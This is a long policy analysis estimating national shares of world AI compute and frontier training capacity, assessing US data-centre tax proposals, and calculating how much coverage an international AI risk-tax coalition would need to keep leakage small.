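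Adding up the entries also counts some projects twice. The smaller Abu Dhabi site is part of the larger one, a campus that its backers want to expand to five gigawatts. The register has separate entries for the 300-megawatt first phase of a Saudi project and for the full 1,500-megawatt project.

The ratings of planned sites are guesses based on power capacity and expected completion date. The estimate for the five-gigawatt campus assumes better chips by 2030, which gives about 4,000 H100e per megawatt, more than three times what GB200 chips achieve. China ranks so low partly because its plans are less public. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

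Excluding planned sites gives a rough upper limit on the compute the Gulf was running. The Emirates have about 0.4 million H100e without the two planned sites in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has about 0.1 million without three large planned entries. The total is 0.5 million, or 3% of the 16 to 17 million H100e the world had in the third quarter of 2025. Some of this was not running either, since it appears to include early phases of the same projects, such as a Saudi system with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that was still an announcement in May 2025. But the register may also have missed some working sites. A reasonable starting point for the Gulf hubs is a share of about 1%, with 3% as an upper limit, though Qatar is not in the ranking's top ten and has no separate figure.

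### Shares for use in coalition estimates

The working values below add up to 100%. The values for the United States and China come from the customs count. The other five are assumptions that divide the remaining 18% within the limits above. An estimator should replace them wherever better national data exist.

The shares cannot all be at the upper ends of their ranges at once. If counting smuggled chips raises China's share from 10% to 13%, for example, the extra three points must come from the countries where those chips were previously counted, most likely in Southeast Asia.

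| Host | Working share of world AI compute | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 70–75% | Customs count; the cluster register gives 75% |
| China | 10% | 7–14% | Customs count; range from the count by owner plus smuggling |
| European Union | 4% | 2–7% | Assumption; under 5% fits the cluster register |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 5% | 3–8% | Assumption |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | 5% | 2–8% | Assumption; minimum from Chinese rentals abroad |
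| Gulf hubs | 1% | 0–3% | Assumption; maximum from the register without large planned sites |
| All other countries | 3% | 1–5% | Assumption; what is left |

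## Narrowing the count to frontier training capacity

Frontier training capacity is the part of the world's AI compute that is large and concentrated enough, or held by the right developers, to train the most capable models. A country's share of it may be higher or lower than its share of all AI compute. Much of the remaining compute is used to answer users' queries, rank posts and advertisements, or serve cloud customers that have no frontier model of their own. Excluding this compute raises the American share from 72% to about 85%. China's share depends on whether compute is counted by developer or by site.

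### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
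| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Sum of the medians | 6.13 | |

The sum is 31% of the 20 million H100e sold by then. It is 38% of the operational stock if chips take one quarter after sale to begin operating (16 million H100e), or 51% if they take two quarters (12 million).

If the errors in the five estimates were independent, the total would probably lie between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of 16 million. The true range is somewhat wider because the Anthropic estimate uses chip data from the OpenAI one, so an error in that data would affect both.

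OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones because two kinds of evidence roughly agree. Its disclosed power capacity gives 1.74 million H100e, and its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. For Anthropic, they disagree. OpenAI's memo about Anthropic implies that it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it.

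The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how their parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about five million H100e, and about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. DeepMind's median is less than a third of Google's total. Meta owned 2.3 million, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used about half of its compute. A count by owner would treat all 7.3 million as equally relevant to frontier AI, although the two laboratories used only about 2.6 million.

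Even the laboratories do not use all of their own compute for training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If half of the five developers' compute went to R&D, that was about 3.1 million H100e, or 19% of the operational stock. Final training runs used even less, since most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments.

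An estimator should usually still count the half of compute used to answer queries, though. A developer can switch many of those chips to training, and a risk tax has to cover what it could train as well as what it is training now. The exception is compute that a cloud company controls and uses to sell access to a developer's model, because the developer may not be able to reassign it. About a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 total was of this kind.

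### From five American companies to an American share

All five developers are American, so calculating national shares also requires an estimate for China. The previous section's figures allow a rough one. China hosted about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. If rentals abroad made up between a fifth and two-fifths of the compute Chinese companies used, those companies used between 2.25 and 3 million H100e in total.

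Nobody has published how much of this went to frontier models. Suppose it was between a third and a half, similar to the five American developers' share of the operational stock. Chinese frontier developers then had between 0.75 and 1.5 million H100e:

China's share = 0.75 ÷ (6.13 + 0.75) = 11%, or 1.5 ÷ (6.13 + 1.5) = 20%

That leaves the United States with 80% to 89%. The calculation probably overstates China's share. It counts chips sold rather than chips running, and it includes all Chinese developers while leaving out any frontier work at Microsoft, Amazon and smaller American companies.

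A good deal of Chinese compute also serves users. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). It intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them, so it would be wrong, at least for now, to count the cluster as training capacity because of its size.

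Counting the operations used to train finished models doesn't require knowing what each chip is used for. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database by country, dividing multinational models equally between the countries involved. The United States and China account for nearly all of it, which suggests that leaving European and other developers out of the calculation above matters little. But the method can't establish the split between the two, because it excludes every model without a compute estimate, and many developers no longer publish the information needed to make one.

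The coalition's share of all compute may also become a better guide to its share of frontier capacity as frontier developers take up more of the total. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had about 18% of the operational stock by these median estimates, to keep growing faster than the industry. If two companies with 20% of the world's compute grew their compute a third faster than the world total, they would double their share in about two and a half years.

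### The largest sites

The other way to narrow the count is by site. The five largest known sites are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's data for November 2026. The table adds sites in six other countries from the same dataset, including the largest one listed for China. Some of the non-US figures are a few months older.

| Site | Country | Owner of the chips | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
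| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | 1,475 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 1,019 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 818 |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 769 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Not identified | 280 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | Possibly ByteDance | 123 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | 84 |
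| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 81 |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave | 51 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | Firmus | 46 |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | Nscale | 32 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track the growth of Huawei's site near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, China. One building, with 19,000 H100e, was running in June 2025, and two more were running by August 2026. In early November, Epoch AI put the site's compute at 7% of that of Colossus 2, in the United States. Colossus 2 has since expanded, which lowers the figure to 5.5%.

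Horinger uses far more power per unit of compute than Colossus 2. It gets about 480 H100e per megawatt (81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts), while Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200. A Chinese site that matched Colossus 2's compute with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips would need about 3.1 gigawatts, two and a half times Colossus 2's power. Analysts who work from satellite images could easily miss a Chinese site of 50,000 H100e, but it's hard to see how they would miss a 3.1-gigawatt site.

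Europe has little at this scale. All of its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100e when the report came out in June. The report also found no major operating concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea, although Epoch AI estimates that the Melbourne site opened two months later.

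### How the American share moves with the cut-off

In June 2026 Epoch AI published dated estimates for each site it tracked. Adding up the estimates for sites operating on 11 June gives the American share at several cut-offs. For Alibaba's Zhangbei site, the totals use 32,000 H100e instead of the June estimate of 130,000, because the chips there are H20s. The lower figure comes from the September copy of Epoch AI's data at Globaia (2026).

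| Smallest site counted, H100e | Operating sites | In the United States | American share of their compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 39 | 35 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| 250,000 | 9 | 8 | 93% |
| 500,000 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The share changes little as the cut-off rises. It rises to 96% at the 100,000 cut-off because three smaller foreign sites, Zhangbei, Batam and Sines, drop out. The later changes come from Nusajaya in Malaysia, which is still counted at 250,000, after most of the American sites have dropped out, but not at 500,000. Epoch AI expected Nusajaya to reach 490,000 in October, which is too close to the top cut-off to be sure that the site falls below it. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

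The count depends much more on which sites Epoch AI has found than on the cut-off. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its data covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September, across 86 sites. Only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The 86 sites had 13.9 million H100e, so the world had about 32 million, and China's 10% would be 3.2 million. Yet the two Chinese sites in the table, together with Zhangbei and two others that Epoch AI has since estimated, come to only 337,000, about a tenth of that figure. If the United States still had 94% of the listed compute, the data included nearly three-fifths of the American total. On that assumption, Epoch AI's coverage of American compute was more than five times as complete as its coverage of Chinese compute.

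To correct for this, we can multiply the capacity of the one known Chinese site above 100,000 H100e by five, which gives about 0.6 million. American sites of that size had 6.4 million in June, and Nusajaya had 0.28 million. The American share falls from 96% to 88%, and China's rises to 8%. This method tends to overstate China's share, because it compares a Chinese figure from the autumn with American figures from June and assumes that large Chinese sites are as hard to find as small ones. But other countries' sites may be missing too. If Malaysia or its neighbours had another 0.3 million H100e at large sites, the American share would be 84%.

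Estimates for Chinese data centers can change a great deal even after Epoch AI has found the site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November it cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e while leaving the power estimate almost unchanged. The revision replaced most of the assumed Ascend 910C chips with other types, including 83,600 H20s.

A fixed cut-off also goes out of date. The record for compute at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a cut-off has to rise by about 10% a month to stay at the same share of the largest site. The cut-off of 100,000 H100e was 13% of the largest site in June and 7% in November. A cut-off at 13% of Colossus 2's present size would be about 190,000 H100e, and no known Chinese site would meet it.

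### Training across several sites

A large site matters less if developers can train one model across several smaller sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through its own batch of data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next step, and this exchange is much slower between cities than inside a building.

For a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full exchange between sites moves 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one trillion bits a second. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the sites stop to exchange results after every step, they spend 44% of their time waiting. If they exchange results only after every 50 steps, they spend less than 2% of their time waiting, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so each operation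 may improve the model a little less.

Developers already work at this scale. Google trained the largest version of Gemini 1.0 across several data centres in 2023, and Amazon's Project Rainier supplies Anthropic with chips at more than one site. Linking data centres would also help China. Three sites in Inner Mongolia (Horinger, Bayin Ulanqab and Envision Galaxy Ulanqab) together have about 252,000 H100e, enough to pass the 250,000 cut-off if counted as one site. But that is only 17% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the sites seem to have different owners, who would have to cooperate or rent to the same developer.

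American companies can also link their sites, so the technique doesn't give China an advantage over them. It brings smaller sites into the count in every country. If the distance between sites didn't hinder training at all, site size wouldn't matter, and each country's frontier share would equal its share of all compute, which is 72% for the United States and 10% for China. So 72% is the sensible lower limit for the American share. Today's share is probably nearer the large-site estimate, because companies are still paying for ever larger campuses, though cheaper construction and power may explain part of that.

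### Capable models from less compute

A cut-off based on the largest American sites may also be higher than training a dangerous model requires. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a 100-megawatt data centre too small for frontier training, and a data centre of that size with recent Nvidia chips holds about 120,000 H100e. But a site with only 17,500 H100e, running at a third of its rated speed, can reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 100 days. All the sites in the table above have more than 17,500 H100e.

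Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If the chips were Ascend 910Cs, which count as about 0.75 H100e each, the cluster had roughly 38,000 H100e. It could perform 10^26 operations in about 46 days at a third of its rated speed, or 77 days at a fifth. It would still be far too small for a count that starts at 100,000.

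Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable and poorly documented software for Chinese chips, and expects the preference to last for at least the next few years. Developers can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they have to, and *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, finds that some have begun to. It also describes growing use of openly released models that need less compute.

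How much this should change the estimate depends on which risk the tax is meant to address. If the danger comes mainly from whichever model is the most capable in the world, the largest sites and best-supplied developers are the right things to count. If it comes from any model above a fixed level of ability, the share of all compute is the safer measure, because the compute needed to reach that level falls as methods improve, and smaller sites will soon be large enough. For example, if the requirement fell by two-thirds in a year, a model that needs 300,000 H100e today would then need 100,000, which Bayin Ulanqab already has.

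### Ranges for the United States and China

If the tax falls on sites, the American share of frontier training capacity could be from 72%, if small linked sites count fully, to about 95%, if Epoch AI has missed few large sites abroad. China's share could be as low as 2%, if Bayin Ulanqab is its only large site, or as high as 14%, the top of the range for its share of all compute. If the tax falls on developers, the American share could be 80–90% and the Chinese share 10–20%. The table's working values are judgements within those ranges.

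| Tax base | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 85% (72–95%) | 8% (2–14%) | 7% |
| Developer | 85% (80–90%) | 14% (10–20%) | 1% |

China's share is larger when compute is counted by developer instead of by site, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. On present evidence, Malaysia has the largest part of the 7% outside the United States and China. If Chinese companies rent the chips at Nusajaya, counting by developer moves about four percentage points of large-site compute from Malaysia to China for that site alone.

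## Adding up the coalitions that might form

A coalition's coverage depends mainly on whether the United States joins. The United States alone would cover about 72% of the world's AI compute by site, so a coalition of every other country would cover 28%. American politicians proposed several taxes on data centres in 2026, but for reasons other than AI risk. The partners that would add most to American coverage look much harder to recruit.

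### Coverage by site

The table adds up the working shares from the country estimates. Its ranges let each host's share vary within its own limits, as long as all the shares total 100%.

| Coalition | Without the Gulf hubs | With the Gulf hubs |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% (70–75%) | 73% (70–78%) |
| United States, EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 81% (75–90%) | 82% (75–90%) |
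| United States and China | 82% (77–89%) | 83% (77–92%) |
| Every country except China | 89% (83–93%) | 90% (86–93%) |
| Every country except the United States | 27% (22–30%) | 28% (25–30%) |
| EU alone | 4% (2–7%) | 5% (2–10%) |

The second row roughly represents the United States and its treaty allies. It includes a few EU members outside NATO, such as Ireland and Austria, and leaves out Australia and Norway. The omission makes little difference so far because the Melbourne and Norwegian sites in the list of large data centres have 97,000 H100e between them, about 0.3% of the world total in September 2026.

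One agreement with China would add about as much coverage as agreements with the 27 EU members, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada combined. If all of them joined the United States, coverage would reach 91%.

The Gulf hubs change each total by about one percentage point, and by three at most. The allied coalition's upper limit stays at 90% even if they join, because China, Southeast Asia and the remaining countries together have at least 10%. Adding the four Southeast Asian hosts (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia) currently makes more difference, raising the allied coalition's coverage from 81% to 86%, with a range of 78–92%. A coverage estimate for a tax that starts in 2028 or later would need to replace the Gulf's 1% with a projection that allows for the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

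### Coverage by developer

A tax on developers gives different totals. The next table lists the same coalitions and includes the Gulf hubs in each "every country except" coalition. Its last two columns count only frontier training capacity.

| Coalition | All AI compute, by site | Frontier capacity, by site | Frontier capacity, by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 85% | 85% |
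| United States and the allies above | 81% | 87% | 86% |
| United States and China | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| Every country except China | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | 15% | 15% |
| EU alone | 4% | 1% | Under 1% |

The American share, estimated at 85%, could be anywhere from 72% to 95% if compute is counted by site and from 80% to 90% if it is counted by developer. The allies' frontier shares are even rougher estimates. They depend on the assumption that Malaysia has about four of the seven percentage points of large-site compute outside the United States and China, and that the allies have about two.

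The American share of frontier capacity is the same whether counted by site or by developer, but the choice changes how much coverage partners would add. Outside China, American developers have 85 of the remaining 86 percentage points, or 99%. If the United States taxed its own developers wherever their compute was located, its allies would add almost nothing to coverage, and the Gulf would add a fraction of a point.

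China becomes more important under a tax on developers because its companies rent chips abroad. The share of compute covered by a coalition of every country except China therefore falls from 92% to 86% between the last two columns, while the share covered by the United States and China together rises from 93% to 99%.

### American proposals to tax data centres

The most detailed American proposal comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles federal tax law. In August 2026, the committee's Democratic staff outlined an excise tax on the gross receipts of US data centres, at a "low single-digit rate", in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. The draft leaves the rate to be decided but makes it higher for data centres that hyperscalers use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook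 For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

When a company trains a model in its own data centre, the data centre has no receipts to tax. The white paper therefore proposes a minimum taxable amount based on costs. It adds part of the cost of the chips and buildings to annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, then adds a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator pays tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever is greater. If a site's yearly costs came to $10 billion and the margin were 20%, the minimum would be $12 billion, and a 3% tax would raise $360 million even if the site had no outside customers.

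The minimum would apply to operators with very large data-centre assets; the white paper suggests a threshold of $25 billion. It would also apply where a customer uses more than half of a site and spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud services and Anthropic roughly $7 billion, both far above the $2 billion threshold.

The tax would exclude small company IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to hyperscalers. For all but the largest firms, it would also exempt the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024. That exemption would reduce coverage only slightly. If sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year, chips from before 2024 will make up about 6% of all compute sold by the end of 2026 (1 ÷ 2.5³).

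Foreign data centres are a bigger gap. The white paper leaves open how to treat those that serve the American market, and suggests that America's lead in advanced data centres and other non-tax barriers may limit avoidance. For data centres in space, it proposes a withholding tax on whatever American taxpayers pay to use a satellite that its operator claims is not an American asset. The same tax could work for a data centre in Malaysia. An American developer renting chips there would owe tax on the rent, which would bring the draft's coverage closer to the developer column. Chips that the developer owned abroad would still need a separate rule, since it pays no rent on them.

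The tax does not put a price on AI risk. The white paper justifies it by pointing to energy prices, drained local resources and disruption to jobs, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents it as a way to fund help for workers. A data centre that streams films would pay as much as one that trains a frontier model if their receipts and customers were alike. The higher rate for hyperscaler use depends on the company's size, not on what it does with the chips. As a side effect, the tax would still make frontier training somewhat more expensive.

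Other proposals have equally distant aims. Senator Ruben Gallego's white paper proposes a 10% excise on data-centre gross revenue, several times Wyden's suggested rate. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* describes Gallego's wider plan as ending tax breaks for data centres and paying for the grid upgrades they require. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wants a tax equal to any state or local incentives a data centre receives, so a site without incentives would owe nothing however much computing it did.

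Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the electricity that data centres use. According to Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, she wants to offset rising household bills and spread the gains from AI more widely. Electricity is easy to meter, but taxing it would charge older chips more for the same computing. Per unit of rated compute, the tax would be around 75% higher on an H100 than on a GB200, so it suits a policy about power bills better than one about dangerous models.

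In their Tax Policy Center commentary, *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. The purpose matters for a coalition because a government that wants revenue has reason to keep data centres growing, while one that wants lower power bills may be pleased to see them leave. Neither has much reason to ask whether the same training run then happens elsewhere.

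### What Congress might pass

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee. The election also gave them a motive. By late November, voters had favoured limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

The votes for a new excise tax are less certain. Akin expects Senate Democrats to hold 55 or 56 seats, four or five short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Tax bills can sometimes pass with a simple majority through reconciliation, a budget procedure, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. Akin also reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, released the tax draft with Wyden. The committee's announcement names Schumer only as a co-sponsor of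 a companion bill on unemployment insurance, so his support for the tax is less clear.

Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass the data-centre taxes as a separate law but could attach them to a larger one. A highway bill needs over $100 billion in new revenue, Congress will have to vote on the debt limit in the second half of 2027, and several of Trump's tax cuts expire at the end of 2028. Akin thinks removing existing tax breaks would be easier than passing a new excise, because some Republicans already support that removal.

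However, removing tax breaks would do little to discourage computing. The proposal with the best revenue estimate, from Senator Mark Warner, would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in its first year. It would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year, while the hyperscalers were expected to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026.

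A new federal charge on American data centres by the end of 2028 is therefore plausible, but a risk tax is much less plausible. Congress would be more likely to reach a risk tax by first taxing data centres for revenue and later adding a surcharge on frontier training. By then the tax office would know who operates the large sites, who uses them and roughly what they cost to run.

### The case against a compute tax

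The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that an American compute tax would send investment abroad and weaken America's lead, but leave the global pace of AI development almost unchanged. It names Brazil and Mexico as the newest places for companies to look for sites, and the United Arab Emirates as a country that has long wanted to become a data-centre hub. ITIF's argument implies leakage close to 100%.

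ITIF also argues that more expensive computing would slow the spread of AI among businesses, when official projections already put American productivity growth at only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, against more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. It also disputes that AI will shrink the tax base. Labour receives about 57% of national income, and ITIF calculates that this share would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year. The point about the tax base answers people who want a compute tax to replace taxes on wages, and is not relevant to a tax meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The lost productivity still matters for such a tax, because a government should weigh it against the harm avoided when choosing a rate.

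ITIF's claims about relocation and productivity also limit each other. If all the taxed work moved to Brazil at little extra cost, American businesses could still use the resulting models over the internet and would lose little productivity. If the tax made AI much more expensive for those businesses, some of the work must have stayed in the United States or stopped. Both effects can happen together, but each would then be smaller than ITIF's argument implies.

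Wyden's staff reply that the tax would neither end data-centre construction nor threaten America's lead. Neither they nor ITIF estimate how much compute would move. Brazil, Mexico and the Emirates belong to groups that together host about 4% of the world's compute. To take in a tenth of what the United States hosts, those groups would have to grow to 2.8 times their present size. That would be impossible in a month but might be possible over a few years of rapid construction.

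The companies that ITIF describes may be looking abroad for reasons other than tax. ITIF attributes their search to opposition from state and federal policymakers, which includes refusals to let companies build at all. Representative Ted Lieu, the likely Democratic chair of a proposed House committee on AI, has similarly warned that blocking construction locally would push it overseas. A company that can't get a permit in Ohio may leave even if there is no tax, and a 2% charge alone may not be enough to make a company leave. The Tax Foundation, a research group, is more cautious than ITIF and says only that the Warner and Wyden plans may drive AI investment overseas.

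The rate also matters, and even a low tax on receipts can take a large share of profit. A 3% tax on receipts takes 30% of the profit of an operator with a 10% margin, unless the operator can pass it on to customers. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even Wyden's low rate could bring total taxes above 100% of data-centre profits in some parts of the United States. That result depends on operators bearing most of the tax. They can probably pass on a good part of it while demand for chips exceeds supply, but if demand weakened they would have a stronger reason to move.

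Critics also object to singling out one industry. Neutrality is a common theme among the specialists in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, and it is a good argument against an arbitrary revenue tax. A risk tax is deliberately not neutral, so the objection becomes an argument for taxing the dangerous activity and little else. None of the current American proposals would do that.

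### Trump's threat to tax building abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump promised "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, rather than on those that build at home, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He gave no rate or starting date and said he had not yet told his own officials. He said China would otherwise "take all of them". The Associated Press reports that he also urged American communities to accept data centres and make the developers pay them.

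The threat has no clear legal basis. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that Trump named no law that would let him act alone. A tariff would be an odd tool, since a data centre in Finland isn't an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the emergency-powers law he had used for tariffs does not authorise them.

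If such a tax became law, it would fall on owners rather than sites, and its effect on coverage would depend on how companies responded. If they built in the United States instead, the American share of compute by site would rise, and a later site tax would cover more. If they built abroad anyway, they would pay US tax on compute that Wyden's draft does not clearly cover. A domestic charge combined with an equal charge on American companies' foreign sites would remove much of those companies' tax incentive to move abroad. Nobody has proposed that combination, and a "tremendous" foreign rate with a low domestic one would still favor building in the United States.

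Leasing could weaken the tax. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, notes that Trump did not say whether the tax would apply to data centres that American companies only rent. An Australian industry body told the magazine that companies renting out shared space own 87% of the country's data-centre capacity. American companies may still own the chips inside those buildings, in which case they would avoid a tax on whoever constructs the building but not a tax on whoever owns the chips.

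Trump's threat would also make an allied coalition harder to form, because it would punish investment in the countries whose cooperation the United States would need. A risk tax could avoid this by exempting sites in any country that charged its own equivalent tax. The host country would keep the revenue, and the company would pay the same tax wherever it built inside the coalition.

### What other governments want

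There is little public evidence of how other governments view a risk tax. There is more on how they view data centres, which several are trying to attract. After Trump's threat, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said his government still wanted American investment. He argued that American companies gain security by spreading their infrastructure across more than one country. Finland has a similar interest, since Google announced in September that it would invest €13 billion there over two years, partly in digital infrastructure.

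An allied coalition would cover 81% of the world's compute, but Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have only about 5% between them. Each could therefore expect to gain more by attracting new sites than it would lose by staying outside the tax. Companies have announced projects in France and South Korea that would be many times larger than anything those countries host now. An allied site tax seems plausible only if the United States moves first, and probably only if it offers the others something in return, such as secure access to chips.

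The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for large training runs that a tax could use. But EU-wide tax laws generally need the agreement of all 27 governments, so Finland or any other host country could block one. An EU-wide tax would cover about 4% of compute counted by site, and less than 1% of frontier capacity counted by developer.

The Gulf hubs have an even stronger reason to refuse, because a new data-centre location competes partly on cost. Their need for American chips gives the United States some influence. Washington could, for example, make a matching tax a condition of large chip sales, though this would be a new use of export controls and would probably face legal challenges. The same approach might work with Malaysia, where advanced American chips now need a licence. It would be less effective with China, which the controls are meant to hold back.

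A joint tax by the United States and China would cover more frontier AI compute than one by any other two countries, but it is among the least likely to happen. Both governments treat AI as a contest. Reuters' *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that Trump defends data centres by warning that China will take whatever America turns away. His administration also tightened the rules on Chinese use of American chips in the same week as his tax threat. The US–China AI dialogue of September 2026 gives officials a place to discuss shared dangers, but a common tax would require much more, including a way to check each other's compute totals. Outside analysts have found Chinese sites holding only about a tenth of the compute China is thought to host, so the United States could not rely on public data to verify a Chinese declaration.

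A coalition of every country except China would avoid that problem and still cover 90% of compute by site. But almost every possible host would have to give up the chance to attract compute by staying untaxed, and each new member would make that chance more valuable to the countries still outside.

### Coordinating without the United States

The closest precedent for a tax of this breadth is the global minimum tax on large companies. More than 140 countries, including the United States and China, committed to the wider reform, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million are supposed to pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they operate. If one country charges less, other countries may collect the difference.

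If a company pays 9% on its profits in a low-tax country, another country can collect the six points needed to reach the 15% minimum. The company then gains nothing by moving profits there, and the low-tax country has reason to raise its own rate and keep the money. A compute tax could copy this rule. If the Emirates charged nothing, a company's home country would collect the coalition's full rate on the company's chips in Abu Dhabi. The rule lowers leakage without requiring every host country to join, but it works only if the home countries of the large chip owners take part.

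The most important home country, the United States, withdrew from the minimum tax, and in January 2026 the participating governments exempted US-based groups from parts of the system. Another country can still top up the tax on profits that American groups earn in its territory, but it gave up the right to collect what those groups underpay elsewhere. A similar exemption from a compute tax would leave site taxes intact but remove the backstop for most of the chips that American companies hold in untaxed countries.

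Axios' *Big tech tax counterpunch makes it in Senate Finance text* (2025) describes a June 2025 Senate proposal to raise taxes by up to 15% in response to foreign taxes that Washington considered unfair. The proposal didn't become law, but a coalition that taxed American AI companies without American consent should expect similar threats.

The minimum tax shows that other countries can keep a coordinated tax going after the United States steps back. They could do so because they still had many large companies of their own to tax. They would have far less frontier AI capacity to tax. Developers outside the United States control 15% of that capacity, and China accounts for 14 of those 15 percentage points. A coalition without the United States or China would cover 18% of all AI compute by site and about 1% of frontier capacity by developer.

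## Working out how much coverage keeps leakage small

An American tax on data-centre sites would cover about 72% of the world's AI compute. About 7% of the cut in American compute would reappear abroad if computing there responds weakly to price, and 46% if it responds strongly. Both leakage figures come from a standard formula in tax economics whose only inputs are the coalition's coverage and two elasticities. The formula assumes that chip factories can adjust their output freely, which they can't in 2026.

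### Deriving the formula

Assume that AI compute trades in a competitive market at a single world price, that customers don't care where the chips are, and that the coalition taxes compute by site. Leakage then depends on:

- s, the coalition's coverage before the tax
- e, the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which users worldwide cut their use of compute when its price rises by 1%
- h, the elasticity of outside supply: the percentage by which untaxed sites expand when the price rises by 1%

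Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute, 720 in the coalition and 280 outside, and both elasticities are 1. The tax makes running chips in the coalition less profitable, so sites there supply less and the world price rises, say by 5%. Users then buy 5% less, which is 50 units. Untaxed sites receive the higher price, so they supply 5% more, which is 14 units. For the world total to fall by 50, the coalition must have cut 64. Leakage is 14 ÷ 64, or 22%.

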